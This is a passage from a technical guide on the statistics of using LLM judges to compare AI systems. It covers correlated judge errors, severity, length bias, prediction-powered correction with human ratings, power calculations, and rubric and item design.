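Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, studied what agreement between judges from different providers shows. Five judges compared responses in 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles between nine systems. In 23 pairings of systems, human voters significantly preferred one side, and Han and Kim checked whether the judges reached the same conclusion. The table covers three inexpensive judges, each from a different provider:

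| Judges | Significant conclusions | Matching the human vote |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

Requiring Luna to agree with Haiku removed six of Luna's seven wrong conclusions, but it left no conclusion for 15 of the 23 pairings. Checking Haiku and Flash-Lite against each other did not help, because both made the same mistake. A tester without human votes would not know whether two judges shared a mistake. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, so its poor results may be due to that setting.

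More verdicts from the same judge often didn't help. With up to 100 verdicts per pairing, Claude Opus 5.5 did not reliably reach the human conclusion on 8 of the 23 pairings, and Luna did not on 16. Human votes reliably reached it on all 23.

### What a panel of judges is worth

Averaging several judges reduces the effect of any one judge's preference. In Anand's model, the average of five judges has one fifth of the system-by-judge variance. When Anand tested the model on groups of two and three judges, the remaining variance was 0.93 to 1.11 times the predicted value.

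The judges have to be different models. The difference between Anand's original judge and its duplicate, the same model reached through another provider, was only 1.4% to 5.0% of the difference between distinct current models. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) also found that the choice of model was the biggest source of disagreement between judges. In its tests on sentiment and toxicity, three-judge panels had less bias when the judges also used different prompts and rating scales.

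Several recent studies nevertheless found that panels contain much less information than their size suggests, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. They measure this with the effective number of judges:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × average correlation)

The correlation is between the judges' errors, and *n* is the number of judges. Nine judges count as nine independent judges if the correlation is 0, and as only one if it is 1.

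In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families label the logical relation between two sentences, on items that 100 people had already labelled. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited panel would be equivalent to only 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, although independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. On this and two similar tasks, the best single judge did about as well as the majority vote or better, but identifying that judge requires human labels.

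Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured errors in choosing the better of two responses. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled the same judge repeatedly. The last two rows of the table apply the formula to their correlations for a panel of five samples:

| Panel | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
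| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Five samples of one MiniMax model (Yang and colleagues) | 0.66–0.71 | 1.3–1.4 |
| Five samples of one Qwen3 model (Yang and colleagues) | 0.94–0.97 | 1.0–1.1 |

A panel can be inaccurate even when the correlation between its judges' errors is low. The ten small judges in the second row had a majority-vote accuracy of 60%, compared with 93% for the three frontier models on the same pairs. Using several providers didn't make the errors more independent. The average correlation was 0.42 between frontier models from different providers and 0.40 between Gemini models.

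These studies all concern right-or-wrong verdicts on single items, so their effective numbers don't carry over directly to the gap between two average rubric scores. If every judge on a panel overrates A's output on item 3, the error affects one of the ten paired differences. Their spread includes this error, and adding more items reduces its effect on the average.

When judges share mistakes, their verdicts shouldn't be counted as separate evidence. In repeated samples of 100 response pairs, Hossain and colleagues found a significant result in 79% of samples when they treated all the votes as independent, but in 52% when they treated each pair as one observation. With ten items and five judges, the tester should therefore average the judges' scores for each output and test the ten differences, as with reruns.

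A preference that all the judges share is more serious, because more items or more judges of the same kind won't remove it. Han and Kim could look for shared preferences because they had human votes. The five judges' support for Anthropic's systems ranged from 11 percentage points below the human vote to 25 points above it, but these errors mostly cancel, and the average is only 4 points too high. All five judges underrated the systems from Mistral and Alibaba, so averaging the judges would still put each company about 12 points below the human vote.

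## Checking the judge against human ratings

To detect a preference that all the judges share, a tester needs ratings from the people whose opinion the claim is about, such as experts or users.

### A consistent judge can be wrong

Reliability is how closely repeated measurements agree, and validity is whether they measure what the tester wants to know. Suppose a judge scores an output 0.3 points higher on average than people do, and its scores vary between reruns with a standard deviation of 0.4. The typical error of one run is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. Averaging five runs lowers it to √(0.3² + 0.4²/5) = 0.35, but more runs can't lower it below 0.3, because every run has the same bias. Averaging several judges likewise reduces only the errors they don't share.

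In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) measured how consistently two small judge models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored the same answers and how closely their scores matched human ratings. GPT-2, an old and weak model, produced 300 answers to 100 questions. Nine people rated every answer from 0 to 100, and each judge scored it three times. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers and Qwen for 92.3%, but their correlations with the average human rating were only 0.275 and 0.340. LLaMA's scores were 23 points too high on average. The two judges' scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.531) than with the human ratings, so checking one judge against the other would have made them seem more reliable than they were.

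The problem is milder with larger panels. Anand compared evaluations of different sizes on SummEval, a set of news summaries from 16 systems that three experts had rated. Going from ten articles and one judge to 50 articles and nine judges raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959. Agreement with the experts' ranking of the systems, measured by Kendall's tau (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation), rose only from 0.596 to 0.710 and was flat over the last four sizes. If there are no ties, the judges and the experts put about 80% of system pairs in the same order in the smallest evaluation and 86% in the largest. The judges also identified only 23% to 32% of the experts' top three systems, against 19% by chance, and adding articles and judges didn't improve this.

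### Severity and scale compression

Severity is a judge's tendency to score lower than a reference, usually human ratings. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured it in a pre-registered audit, with hypotheses and analyses fixed before data collection. Twelve judges scored each of 977 Brazilian practice essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe 189 points below, a spread of 219 points. On a 1-to-5 scale, a proportional spread would be almost 0.9 points.

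Correlation doesn't measure how harshly a judge scores, because subtracting 200 points from every score leaves the correlation unchanged. The twelve judges' correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. On a second set of 1,400 English essays, the judges' average scores differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, while those of two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

Severity cancels out of the gap between A and B, but only if the same judge scored both. A tester who compares new scores for A with stored scores for B may break this condition by using a newer version of the judge. Sunkavalli examined five version changes, and all of them shifted the scores:

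| Change of judge | Shift, 0-to-1000 scale | Same share of a 1-to-5 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.08 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | −0.28 |

Three of these shifts are at least about as large as the gap in the running example, so the tester should rescore both systems' outputs whenever the judge changes. Keeping a fixed set of outputs to rescore also helps detect shifts. With 20 essays scored under both versions, a paired t test had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts.

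Severity can also depend on the quality of the output. The judges scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human scores on average and the strongest fifth 216 points below. This is scale compression, in which a judge uses a narrower range than people do. Some of the apparent compression is due to chance, because the essays with the highest human scores were partly lucky in their rater, and a second person would probably have scored them lower too. To remove this effect, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one rater's scores and compared the judges with the other rater. Compression remained in two of the four sets of essays, was absent in one and was reversed in the other.

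A judge that compresses the rating scale shrinks the gap between systems. If its score rises by only 0.6 points for each point in the human rating, a gap of 0.5 in human ratings becomes 0.3 in the judge's scores. Even a perfectly measured gap of 0.3 is therefore a poor guide to the size of the difference in human ratings.

A common way to correct for a judge's severity is to have people score a few outputs and shift the judge's scores to match. In the audit, doing this with ten essays reduced the judges' typical error from 191 points to 167, and using 100 essays reduced it only to 160. But shifting A's and B's scores by the same amount does not change the gap between them.

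### A length preference that produces the whole gap

A bias creates a false gap between two systems when it favors something one of them does more, such as writing long answers. In Anand's data from three public benchmarks, longer responses to the same item tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.25. Length explained 13% to 17% of the variance between systems, which Anand interprets as verbosity being counted as quality. Some of the higher scores may be deserved, because a longer answer can be more complete. Human ratings also rose slightly with length in Tiwari's study, with a correlation of 0.16.

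The correlation was almost zero on items that set explicit limits on length and format, so a tester can reduce the problem by stating the desired length in each prompt. Self-preference had a small effect in the same data.

To see what a length preference can do, suppose A and B answer 100 items and people would rate them equally good on average. A's answers are longer, and on 30 of the items the judge gives A one point more than people would. On 15 of these, people preferred B by one point and the judge records a tie. On the other 15, people saw a tie and the judge prefers A:

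| | A ahead by 1 | Tie | B ahead by 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 25 | 50 | 25 | 0.0 |
| Judge's scores | 40 | 50 | 10 | 0.3 |

The judge's results have the same proportions as the running example, with ten times as many items. The standard error is 0.064, the 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.43, and the t, sign, Wilcoxon and permutation tests all give p-values below 0.0001. These tests correctly show that this judge prefers A, but they can't show that the preference comes entirely from length.

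Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that a tester can't subtract the effect of length using only the judges' pairwise preferences. A preference for long answers fits those data equally well as a bias or as a sign that the long answers are better. In 48 sets of real judgments, every assumed size of the bias fitted equally well, and 26 times as many comparisons didn't help. Separating bias from quality takes outside information, such as a set of trusted reference cases. With that information, correcting for bias improved the rankings from five inexpensive judges but made no difference for the most capable ones.

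### Human raters also disagree

Human ratings are an imperfect standard. On SummEval, Anand compared how much raters disagreed about particular systems with how much the systems really differed. The ratio was 0.07 to 0.13 for LLM judges, 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for crowd workers, so two LLM judges ranked the systems as reproducibly as three experts. However, LLM judges can agree because they share mistakes, and Anand notes that this dated summarisation task probably makes them look better than they are.

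People disagree more when quality is hard to define. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers which of two research proposals was better. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores, and the benchmark includes only judgments they felt strongly about. Even so, the estimated human agreement on the 92 pairs was only 77%. Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' preference 60% of the time (95% interval about 50% to 70%), so it did worse than the researchers and may have done no better than guessing.

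A single expert's ratings are a weak standard for a task like judging research ideas. It is better to average the ratings of several people who don't know which system wrote which output. If they still disagree widely, the rubric may be too vague for a gap of a few tenths of a point between systems to mean much, whether people or a model assign the scores.

### Correcting the gap with prediction-powered inference

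Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many judge scores with a smaller number of human ratings. The judge scores both systems on all *N* items, and people rate both outputs on *n* of them, chosen at random. On each of these *n* items, the judge's error is its difference between A and B minus the human difference. The average error is then subtracted from the judge's gap:

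corrected gap = judge's gap on all *N* items − average judge error on the *n* rated items

The standard error is:

standard error² = variance of human differences / *N* + variance of judge errors × (1/*n* − 1/*N*)

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain if people rated every item, and the second is the uncertainty added by having people rate only *n* of them.

In the 100-item example, suppose people rate both outputs on 30 random items. They prefer A by one point on eight, prefer B by one point on seven and see no difference on fifteen, so the human gap is 0.03. The judge gives A one point too many on nine of the 30 items, so its average error is 0.30. Subtracting this error from the judge's gap of 0.30 on all 100 items gives a corrected gap of 0.

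The human differences have a variance of 0.516 and the judge's errors have a variance of 0.217. The squared standard error is 0.516/100 + 0.217 × (1/30 − 1/100) = 0.0102, and the standard error is 0.101. The last two intervals in the table use the t multiplier for 30 items, 2.045:

| Data | Gap | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, 100 items | 0.30 | 0.064 | 0.17 to 0.43 |
| People, 30 items | 0.03 | 0.131 | −0.23 to 0.30 |
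| Judge corrected with 30 human-rated items | 0.00 | 0.101 | −0.21 to 0.21 |

The corrected interval is wider than the one from the judge's scores alone, but it estimates the gap between the systems in human ratings. It is narrower than the interval from the human ratings alone because the judge's scores add information about the other 70 items. Without the judge, people would have to rate about 50 items to get the same precision.

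The tester doesn't need to know what causes the bias, but the rated items must be a random sample. Choosing items where the judge's score looks odd would distort the correction. The tester also shouldn't use the same items to improve the judge's prompt, because the judge would then look more accurate on them than on the rest. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human-rated items, and the accompanying software requires at least 15. Newer versions of the method give the judge's scores a weight between 0 and 1, estimated from the data, so that a poor judge has little influence.

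Many researchers instead report that the judge agrees well with people and then run significance tests on its uncorrected scores. In Arawjo's simulations with 1-to-5 scores, this produced the most false positives when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90, a range usually described as almost perfect. This is probably because such a judge's scores have little random noise, so even a small bias easily becomes statistically significant.

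Arawjo also gives a real example in which model judges found a small but significant difference that trained human raters did not. A panel of six judges scored 860 student essays on four topics from 1 to 5. Agreement with human raters on a random sample was 0.66, which counts as "substantial". The judges scored essays on one topic 0.17 points lower than essays on another (p = 0.0003). Trained raters had also scored all 860 essays, and their scores showed no significant difference between the topics (p = 0.47). After correction with 30 human-rated essays per topic, the difference in the judges' scores was no longer significant either.

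A judge's bias can also hide a real improvement. In a simulated example, a new prompt makes a system's writing shorter and improves it by 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge favors longer writing. On 60 items, the judge scores the new prompt 0.08 points lower than the old one. After correction with human ratings on 15 of those items, the new prompt scores 1.43 points higher, and the interval for that difference excludes zero.

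### How many human ratings a correction needs

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, treats the question as one of study design. In the first stage the judge scores everything, and in the second people rate a random part of it. For a simple random sample, if the judge's scores are used as they are, the estimate is the same as the corrected gap above. Kim works out how many human ratings are needed to match a study in which people rate *n\** items and there is no judge. However many items the judge scores, the number can't fall below:

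minimum human ratings = *n\** × (1 − *R*²)

*R*² is the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings. If *R*² is 0.7, matching the precision of 200 human ratings alone takes at least 60 human ratings combined with judge scores. It takes 65 human ratings with 2,000 judge scores, and just under 100 with 400. If *R*² is 0.1, the judge can replace at most a tenth of the human ratings.

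In a paired comparison, *R*² should be calculated from the differences between A's and B's scores, which may correlate less than the scores do. A judge's scores will correlate with human ratings if it recognises hard items, even if it can't tell which system did better on them. Arawjo suggests aiming for an *R*² of at least 0.4, which makes each human rating worth about one and a half, and not using the judge if *R*² is below 0.2.

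If the judge predicts human ratings well for one kind of item and badly for another, Kim recommends collecting more human ratings where it does badly. Compared with spreading the ratings evenly, this saves at most 13% in the cases shown. The calculation of how many human ratings to collect depends on an *R*² from a pilot study, and if that value is too high, the main study will have too few.

### Modelling the bias or testing the judge

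Prediction-powered inference corrects the gap without explaining it. The Bridge model by Maia Polo and colleagues tries to identify the cause. In simplified form:

judge's underlying score = *β* × human underlying score + *γ* × length

Here *β* measures how strongly the judge responds to what people value, and *γ* measures how much extra it gives for length. The tester first estimates the probability of each score the judge could give an output, either from the judge's token probabilities or by running it many times, and then converts these probabilities into a continuous score. An ordinal regression predicts the human ratings from that score and the output's length. If *γ* is clearly above zero, the judge rewards length more than people do, and the fitted model can remove the excess.

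In tests with six judges and two benchmarks, the model improved agreement with human ratings. But it can only correct for features the tester included. If the judge scores A higher for its confident tone and the model includes only length, the bias from tone remains.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test of whether a judge can replace a human rater. The test needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 rated examples. It leaves out one rater at a time and checks whether the judge or that rater came closer to the other raters on each example. If the other two raters gave an output a 4 and a 5, a judge's score of 4 is closer to theirs than the omitted rater's 3, so the judge wins that example. A significance test then compares the judge's wins with the omitted rater's, with an allowance for the judge being cheaper. The judge passes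 if it beats at least half of the raters after a correction for multiple tests. On nine of ten data sets, at least one of the six models tested passed with some prompt.

A judge can pass this test and still produce a false gap of 0.3 between two systems. If human raters often differ by a point at random, a judge that usually gives the consensus score can do better than them on the test even if it adds a point to three in ten of A's outputs, raising A's mean score by 0.3. The raters' random errors would average out over many items, but the judge's would not, because they all favour A.

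### When there are only ten items

None of these methods works well with ten items. The Bridge model would have to estimate four cutpoints as well as *β* and *γ* from at most twenty human-rated outputs, nearly all scored 4 or 5. Calderon and colleagues recommend a rank-based version of their test for fewer than 30 examples, but ten items give only twenty outputs, well short of the 50 to 100 they ask for.

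Prediction-powered inference can be used with ten items, but it saves little human rating work. With the variances from the 100-item example, the corrected gap would have a standard error of 0.27 if people rated five of the items, compared with 0.23 if they rated all ten. The 0.27 estimate would also be unreliable, because the judge's errors would be known for only five items. When people rate all ten, the judge's scores cancel out of the formula and the corrected gap equals the human gap.

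Rating all twenty outputs by hand is therefore the better choice if suitable raters are available. Physicians in the study by Croxford and colleagues needed ten minutes per summary, so at that rate one rater would take over three hours. Lawyers' judgments in *JudgmentBench* cost $16 each, which would make the total about $320. Using three raters would triple the total time and cost. A model judge becomes worthwhile when there are too many items to rate by hand. Arawjo's software applies the correction only when the judge has scored at least 50 items.

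With human ratings, the result is about what people prefer, but the sample is still only ten items. With a standard error of 0.23, the gap between systems would have to exceed about 0.5 points to be statistically significant. Ten items are also too few to show reliably whether the judge is biased or whether a second judge would agree with it.

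## Planning a comparison that can detect a few tenths of a point

Before collecting scores, a tester can calculate how many items, outputs and judges are needed to detect a gap of 0.3 points. The answer depends on how much the paired differences vary, how much judges disagree about the two systems, and how often the tester is willing to miss a real gap.

### Power and the minimum detectable effect

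Power is the probability that a study finds a significant gap when a true gap of a stated size exists. The same ten-item comparison can have high power to detect a gap of one point but low power to detect a gap of 0.3. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means missing a real gap of the stated size one time in five.

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true gap that a study has 80% power to detect. It is easily confused with the MDD, which is a threshold for the observed gap. In a large sample, the MDD is 1.96 standard errors and the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 standard errors. If the true gap equals the MDD, the observed gap falls below that threshold about half the time, so the power is only 50%.

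In the running example, the smallest significant gap is 0.48 and the minimum detectable effect is 0.67. If A's true lead is 0.3, a comparison on ten items has 24% power, so about three in four such comparisons would miss the lead. Twenty items would raise the power to 47%, and thirty would raise it to 65%.

### How many items a gap of 0.3 requires

Miller gives a formula for the number of items. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, it is:

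number of items = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the paired differences / (true gap)²

The 1.96 is the cutoff for significance. The 0.84 is how many standard errors beyond that cutoff the true gap must lie for 80% of possible results to exceed it. With a variance of 0.456 and a true gap of 0.3, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.456 / 0.09, or about 40 items. It uses the normal curve, and switching to the t distribution adds about two more:

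| True gap | Items needed, standard deviation 0.675 | Items needed, standard deviation 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 | 34 |
| 0.3 | 42 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 92 | 199 |
| 0.1 | 360 | 787 |

Halving the gap to be detected roughly quadruples the number of items needed. In Miller's example, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points, equivalent to 0.12 on a 1-to-5 scale, takes 969 questions. Detecting a gap of 0.3 takes 42 items, or 84 scores for two systems, and the judge's fee would be a modest $4 to $23 at the prices given earlier.

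The standard deviation of 0.675 comes from only ten differences, so it is only a rough estimate. If the differences are normally distributed, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.46 to 1.23, and the number of items needed to detect a gap of 0.3 could be from about 21 to 135. Earlier comparisons with more items give a better estimate. Without them, planning for a standard deviation of 1.0 is safer.

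The tester also has to assume a true gap. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, criticise the two usual ways of choosing one. Using a pilot study's estimate is risky because pilots are small, and the ones that look interesting have usually overestimated the effect. Using the smallest effect that would matter in practice can also be too optimistic, because the true effect may be smaller still. This second problem is less serious for a developer, who loses little by missing a gap too small to matter. A table of several possible gaps, like the one above, avoids relying on a single guess.

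### Why a significant result from ten items overstates the gap

The observed gap has to reach 0.48 to be significant, so if the true gap is 0.3, any significant result in A's favour will be at least 1.6 times the true gap. Gelman and Carlin call the average overstatement among significant results the exaggeration ratio. It is only 1.12 when a study has 80% power, but becomes a problem when power falls below 50%. Below 10%, a significant result also has a real chance of pointing in the wrong direction.

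The figure of 1.6 assumes that the differences always have the same spread. In practice the spread varies, so a gap of 0.4 can pass the t test if it comes from four one-point wins and six ties. Suppose instead that A beats B by one point on 40% of items, loses by one point on 10% and ties on the rest, so that the true gap is 0.3. Across all possible results for ten items, the t test has a power of 27%, and the significant gaps average 0.53, or 1.8 times the true gap. The exact tests have a power of only 9%.

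A smaller true gap makes this much worse. If A wins 30% of items and loses 20%, the true gap is 0.1. About 7% of ten-item comparisons would then be significant on the t test. Those significant comparisons would show an average gap of 0.49, and one in eight of them would favour B, the weaker system.

Overstated gaps also lead to follow-up studies that are too small. A tester who assumed that a measured gap of 0.53 was accurate would plan a second comparison with 15 items, which would have only a 36% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.3.

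*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a reply to Gelman and Carlin, argues that exaggeration ratios are of limited help in designing studies or interpreting results. It recommends instead reporting the smallest effect that could have been significant, or correcting the estimate for selection. In the running example, that smallest effect is the 0.48 above, which is easier to report than an exaggeration ratio because it doesn't require a guess about the true gap.

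### Underpowered studies in language research

Language researchers ran comparisons that were too small well before they used models as judges. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, examined 117 comparisons based on human ratings, from 41 papers at a major 2019 conference. Of the comparisons, 69% used 100 items or fewer and only 18% used more than 200.

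Card and colleagues simulated the most common design, three raters and 100 items, with the amount of rater variation found in most of their large data sets. It reached 80% power only for differences of at least a fifth of the scale, or 0.8 points on a 1-to-5 scale. Even with less variable raters, detecting a difference of 0.2 points on that scale took ten or more raters for each of the 100 items.

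Some tests with answer keys were also too small. On one with 147 questions, a new model would have had to beat the best existing one by about 5.3 percentage points for the comparison to have 80% power. Papers reported an average improvement of 1.7 points on that test.

If researchers mainly published lucky results, the smallest studies should show the largest differences. Card and colleagues found only a weak, nonsignificant trend of this kind. Their evidence that studies were too small is stronger than their evidence that published differences were inflated.

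A recommended way to estimate power is by simulation. The tester assumes a true gap and sources of variation, generates thousands of artificial data sets from those assumptions, runs the planned test on each, and counts how often it finds the gap. This works for any test and any kind of score.

### When ten items are enough

A ten-item comparison has 80% power when the true gap is about as large as the standard deviation of the paired differences. With the running example's spread, it would detect a true gap of one point about 99% of the time. Gaps that large are common between a current model and a much older one, or between a working prompt and a broken one. A one-point gap also exceeds the MDD that allows for judges' preferences, which is 0.69, or 0.79 with the t multiplier.

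A small spread in the score differences helps detection as much as a large gap does. If each score is an average over several criteria and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, ten items are enough to detect a gap of 0.3.

Ten items can also reveal frequent faults. If a system fails on 30% of items, there is a 97% chance of seeing at least one failure in ten. For a fault that affects 5% of items, the chance is 40%.

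### Dividing a budget between items and judges

Miller's formula covers only the gap that one judge would find. For a claim that other judges would agree, the table applies Anand's crossed model to the MT-Bench variances from the earlier calculation, with one run per judge:

| Items × judges | Scores per system | MDD, 0-to-5 scale | MDD, 1-to-5 scale | Minimum detectable effect, 1-to-5 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
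| 10 × 1 | 10 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| 100 × 1 | 100 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 20 × 5 | 100 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| 30 × 4 | 120 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 60 × 6 | 360 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| 100 × 5 | 500 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 108 × 10 | 1,080 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

A comparison based on 100 scores is more reliable when five judges each score 20 items than when one judge scores 100. Detecting a true gap of about 0.3 points on a 1-to-5 scale takes roughly 100 items and five judges. If the claim is only about one judge, and the scores are as steady as in the running example, it takes 42 items.

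The designs with 30 × 4, 60 × 6 and 108 × 10 are Anand's best allocations for 120, 360 and 1,080 judge calls per system. They follow from a simple rule. With one run per judge and a fixed number of calls, the error is smallest when:

items / judges = system-by-item variance / system-by-judge variance

For MT-Bench this ratio is 0.286 / 0.029, or about ten items per judge. With a budget of ten calls, that means ten items and one judge, which is the common design. This design divides the calls well, but ten calls are far too few.

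A single run was best at every budget Anand examined, because a call used on a new item or a new judge reduces the rerun noise as much as a second run would, and also reduces other variation. Extra runs make sense mainly when the tester has no more items or judges to add.

The best ratio of items to judges depends on both the judges and the items. If current judges differ from the full panel only in their smaller system-by-judge variance, as assumed earlier, the ratio for MT-Bench rises to about 26, and the best use of 120 calls is roughly 55 items and two judges. On the items Anand had screened to separate systems, the best design for 120 calls was 20 items and six judges. Anand's calculation counts only judge calls. If writing an item takes an hour of an expert's time, the tester should use fewer items and more judges than the calculation gives.

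### When extra outputs are worth it

Testers can also collect several outputs per item, which reduces the part of the variance that comes from the outputs. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions scored right or wrong, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Using about three times as many questions, with one answer each, would lower it by the same amount and require less than a third as many answers in total.

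In the running example, if half of the variance of 0.456 comes from the outputs, using four outputs per item would reduce the number of items needed to detect a gap of 0.3 from 42 to 27. But each system would have to produce 108 outputs instead of 42, and the judge would have to score them all. Extra outputs are a good choice when new items are expensive or don't exist, for example when the items are a company's 27 past legal disputes.

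### Why some studies recommend many more ratings per item

Research on human ratings seems to support the opposite advice. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) studied how to divide a fixed number of ratings among items when comparing two models that predict human ratings, such as how toxic people find a comment. Using simulations fitted to real data sets, they compared a near-perfect model with a slightly worse one. For several measures, the best designs had fewer items and as many as 100 ratings on each. Even with 1,000 items, detecting a significant difference on their main measure required at least 25 raters per item.

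That main measure is the average absolute error, which is the distance between a model's average rating and people's average rating on each item, averaged across items. Noise in the ratings raises this error for good and bad models alike. Suppose individual ratings of an item have a standard deviation of 1, a perfect model's ratings have the same distribution as people's, and a worse model's ratings are 0.3 too high. With one rating from the model and one from a person on each item, the average error is 1.13 for the perfect model and 1.15 for the worse one. With 100 ratings from each, the errors are 0.11 and 0.30, a difference that is much easier to detect.

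The gap between A and B avoids this problem because it averages signed differences. If the judge scores A too high on one item and too low on the next, the errors tend to cancel, so more items directly reduce the noise in the gap. Homan and colleagues also found that the best design depends on the measure. When they counted the items on which each model came closer to the human ratings, more items with fewer ratings worked better.

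Their simulations treat ratings on different items as independent, as if no one rated more than one item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption by tracking who gave each rating. In one of its data sets, 123 people each rated all 350 conversations for safety. Tracking raters across items raised the p-values, and the best number of ratings per item for average absolute error rose from 40 to 100. In a data set of social media comments, the total number of ratings needed to find a significant difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500, although it was still best to collect one rating per item.

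Raters who carry their habits from item to item affect scores the way a judge with a preference does, so more raters are needed. The human studies and Anand agree on this. Anand's allocations are the better guide for a gap between two average scores because they are designed for that measure.

### A better rubric and scale

Changing the judge's instructions takes almost no effort. Anand scored the same MT-Bench prompts with a general 0-to-5 rubric and with the benchmark's own instructions, 1-to-10 scale, and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. On matched data, differences between systems accounted for 4.8% of the variance in scores with the general rubric and 8.4% with the benchmark's method. The number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 with 30 items fell from 18 to 3.

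The MDD fell much less, from 0.61 to 0.56 on a common 0-to-5 scale. Most of the improvement came from the systems' averages moving further apart. The variance between systems roughly doubled, which would make a typical gap about 1.4 times as large and easier to detect.

Anand changed the instructions, the scale and the reference answers together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends reference answers for a good reason: a judge without one may grade how plausible a response sounds. More detailed criteria do not always help. In Anand's pilot for choosing items, a checklist separated systems about four times worse than a single overall score.

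The evidence on scale length is mixed. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six models rated 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Overall, the models agreed best with people on the 0-to-5 scale and worst on the 0-to-10 scale, but the best scale differed between benchmarks. This doesn't contradict Anand's result with a 1-to-10 scale, because agreeing with people and separating systems are different goals.

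Li and colleagues let raters use fractions on every scale, so their study compared ranges more than numbers of steps. It gives no reason to abandon a 1-to-5 scale, and the range matters less than how much of it the judge uses. Nearly all the scores in the running example are 4s or 5s, so rewriting the level descriptions to spread good responses across three or four levels would help more than adding levels the judge never uses.

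The tester should also use one scale throughout. Li and colleagues found that the same model's scores for the same items, on MT-Bench and on news summaries, often disagreed across scales even after they converted the scores to a common range.

### Items that separate the systems

An item on which every system scores 5 doesn't show which is better. Neither does an item so hard that every system scores 1, so choosing difficult items isn't enough. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) therefore recommends choosing items that produce a wide spread of responses.

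Anand tested this by writing 71 items designed to make the systems' scores differ. Some contained a false premise, some combined several constraints, and some had a format or fact that the judge could check. Five systems answered each item, and a single judge, not used in the main study, scored the answers twice. Anand kept the 38 items with the most variation between systems.

In the main study, the systems' averages spanned 2.63 points on the screened items, compared with 1.09 on MT-Bench. But the screened items were also noisier, because items that separate systems strongly often rank them in different orders. The MDD in points was about twice as large as on MT-Bench. Relative to the spread between systems, the MDD was smaller on the screened items, at 1.77 standard deviations against 2.67. It was smaller still on Arena-Hard, at 1.57, without Anand's screening.

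Screening helped much less when the systems were similar. Among ten current frontier models, differences between systems accounted for only 1.9% of the variance on the screened items, compared with 2.8% on MT-Bench and 15.7% on Arena-Hard. Items that separate a weak model from a strong one may be easy for all strong models, so a tester comparing two similar systems should screen items with systems about as good as those two.

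The screening should use different systems, or at least different outputs, from those in the final comparison. For example, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *PersistBench* by searching for prompts that made three models misuse stored memories, then checking the best candidates on three other models. If the tester in the running example dropped the five tied items, the gap would double from 0.3 to 0.6 without any new evidence. Even with proper screening, the result applies only to items of the selected kind, and the gap on everyday tasks will probably be smaller.

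### Asking which output is better

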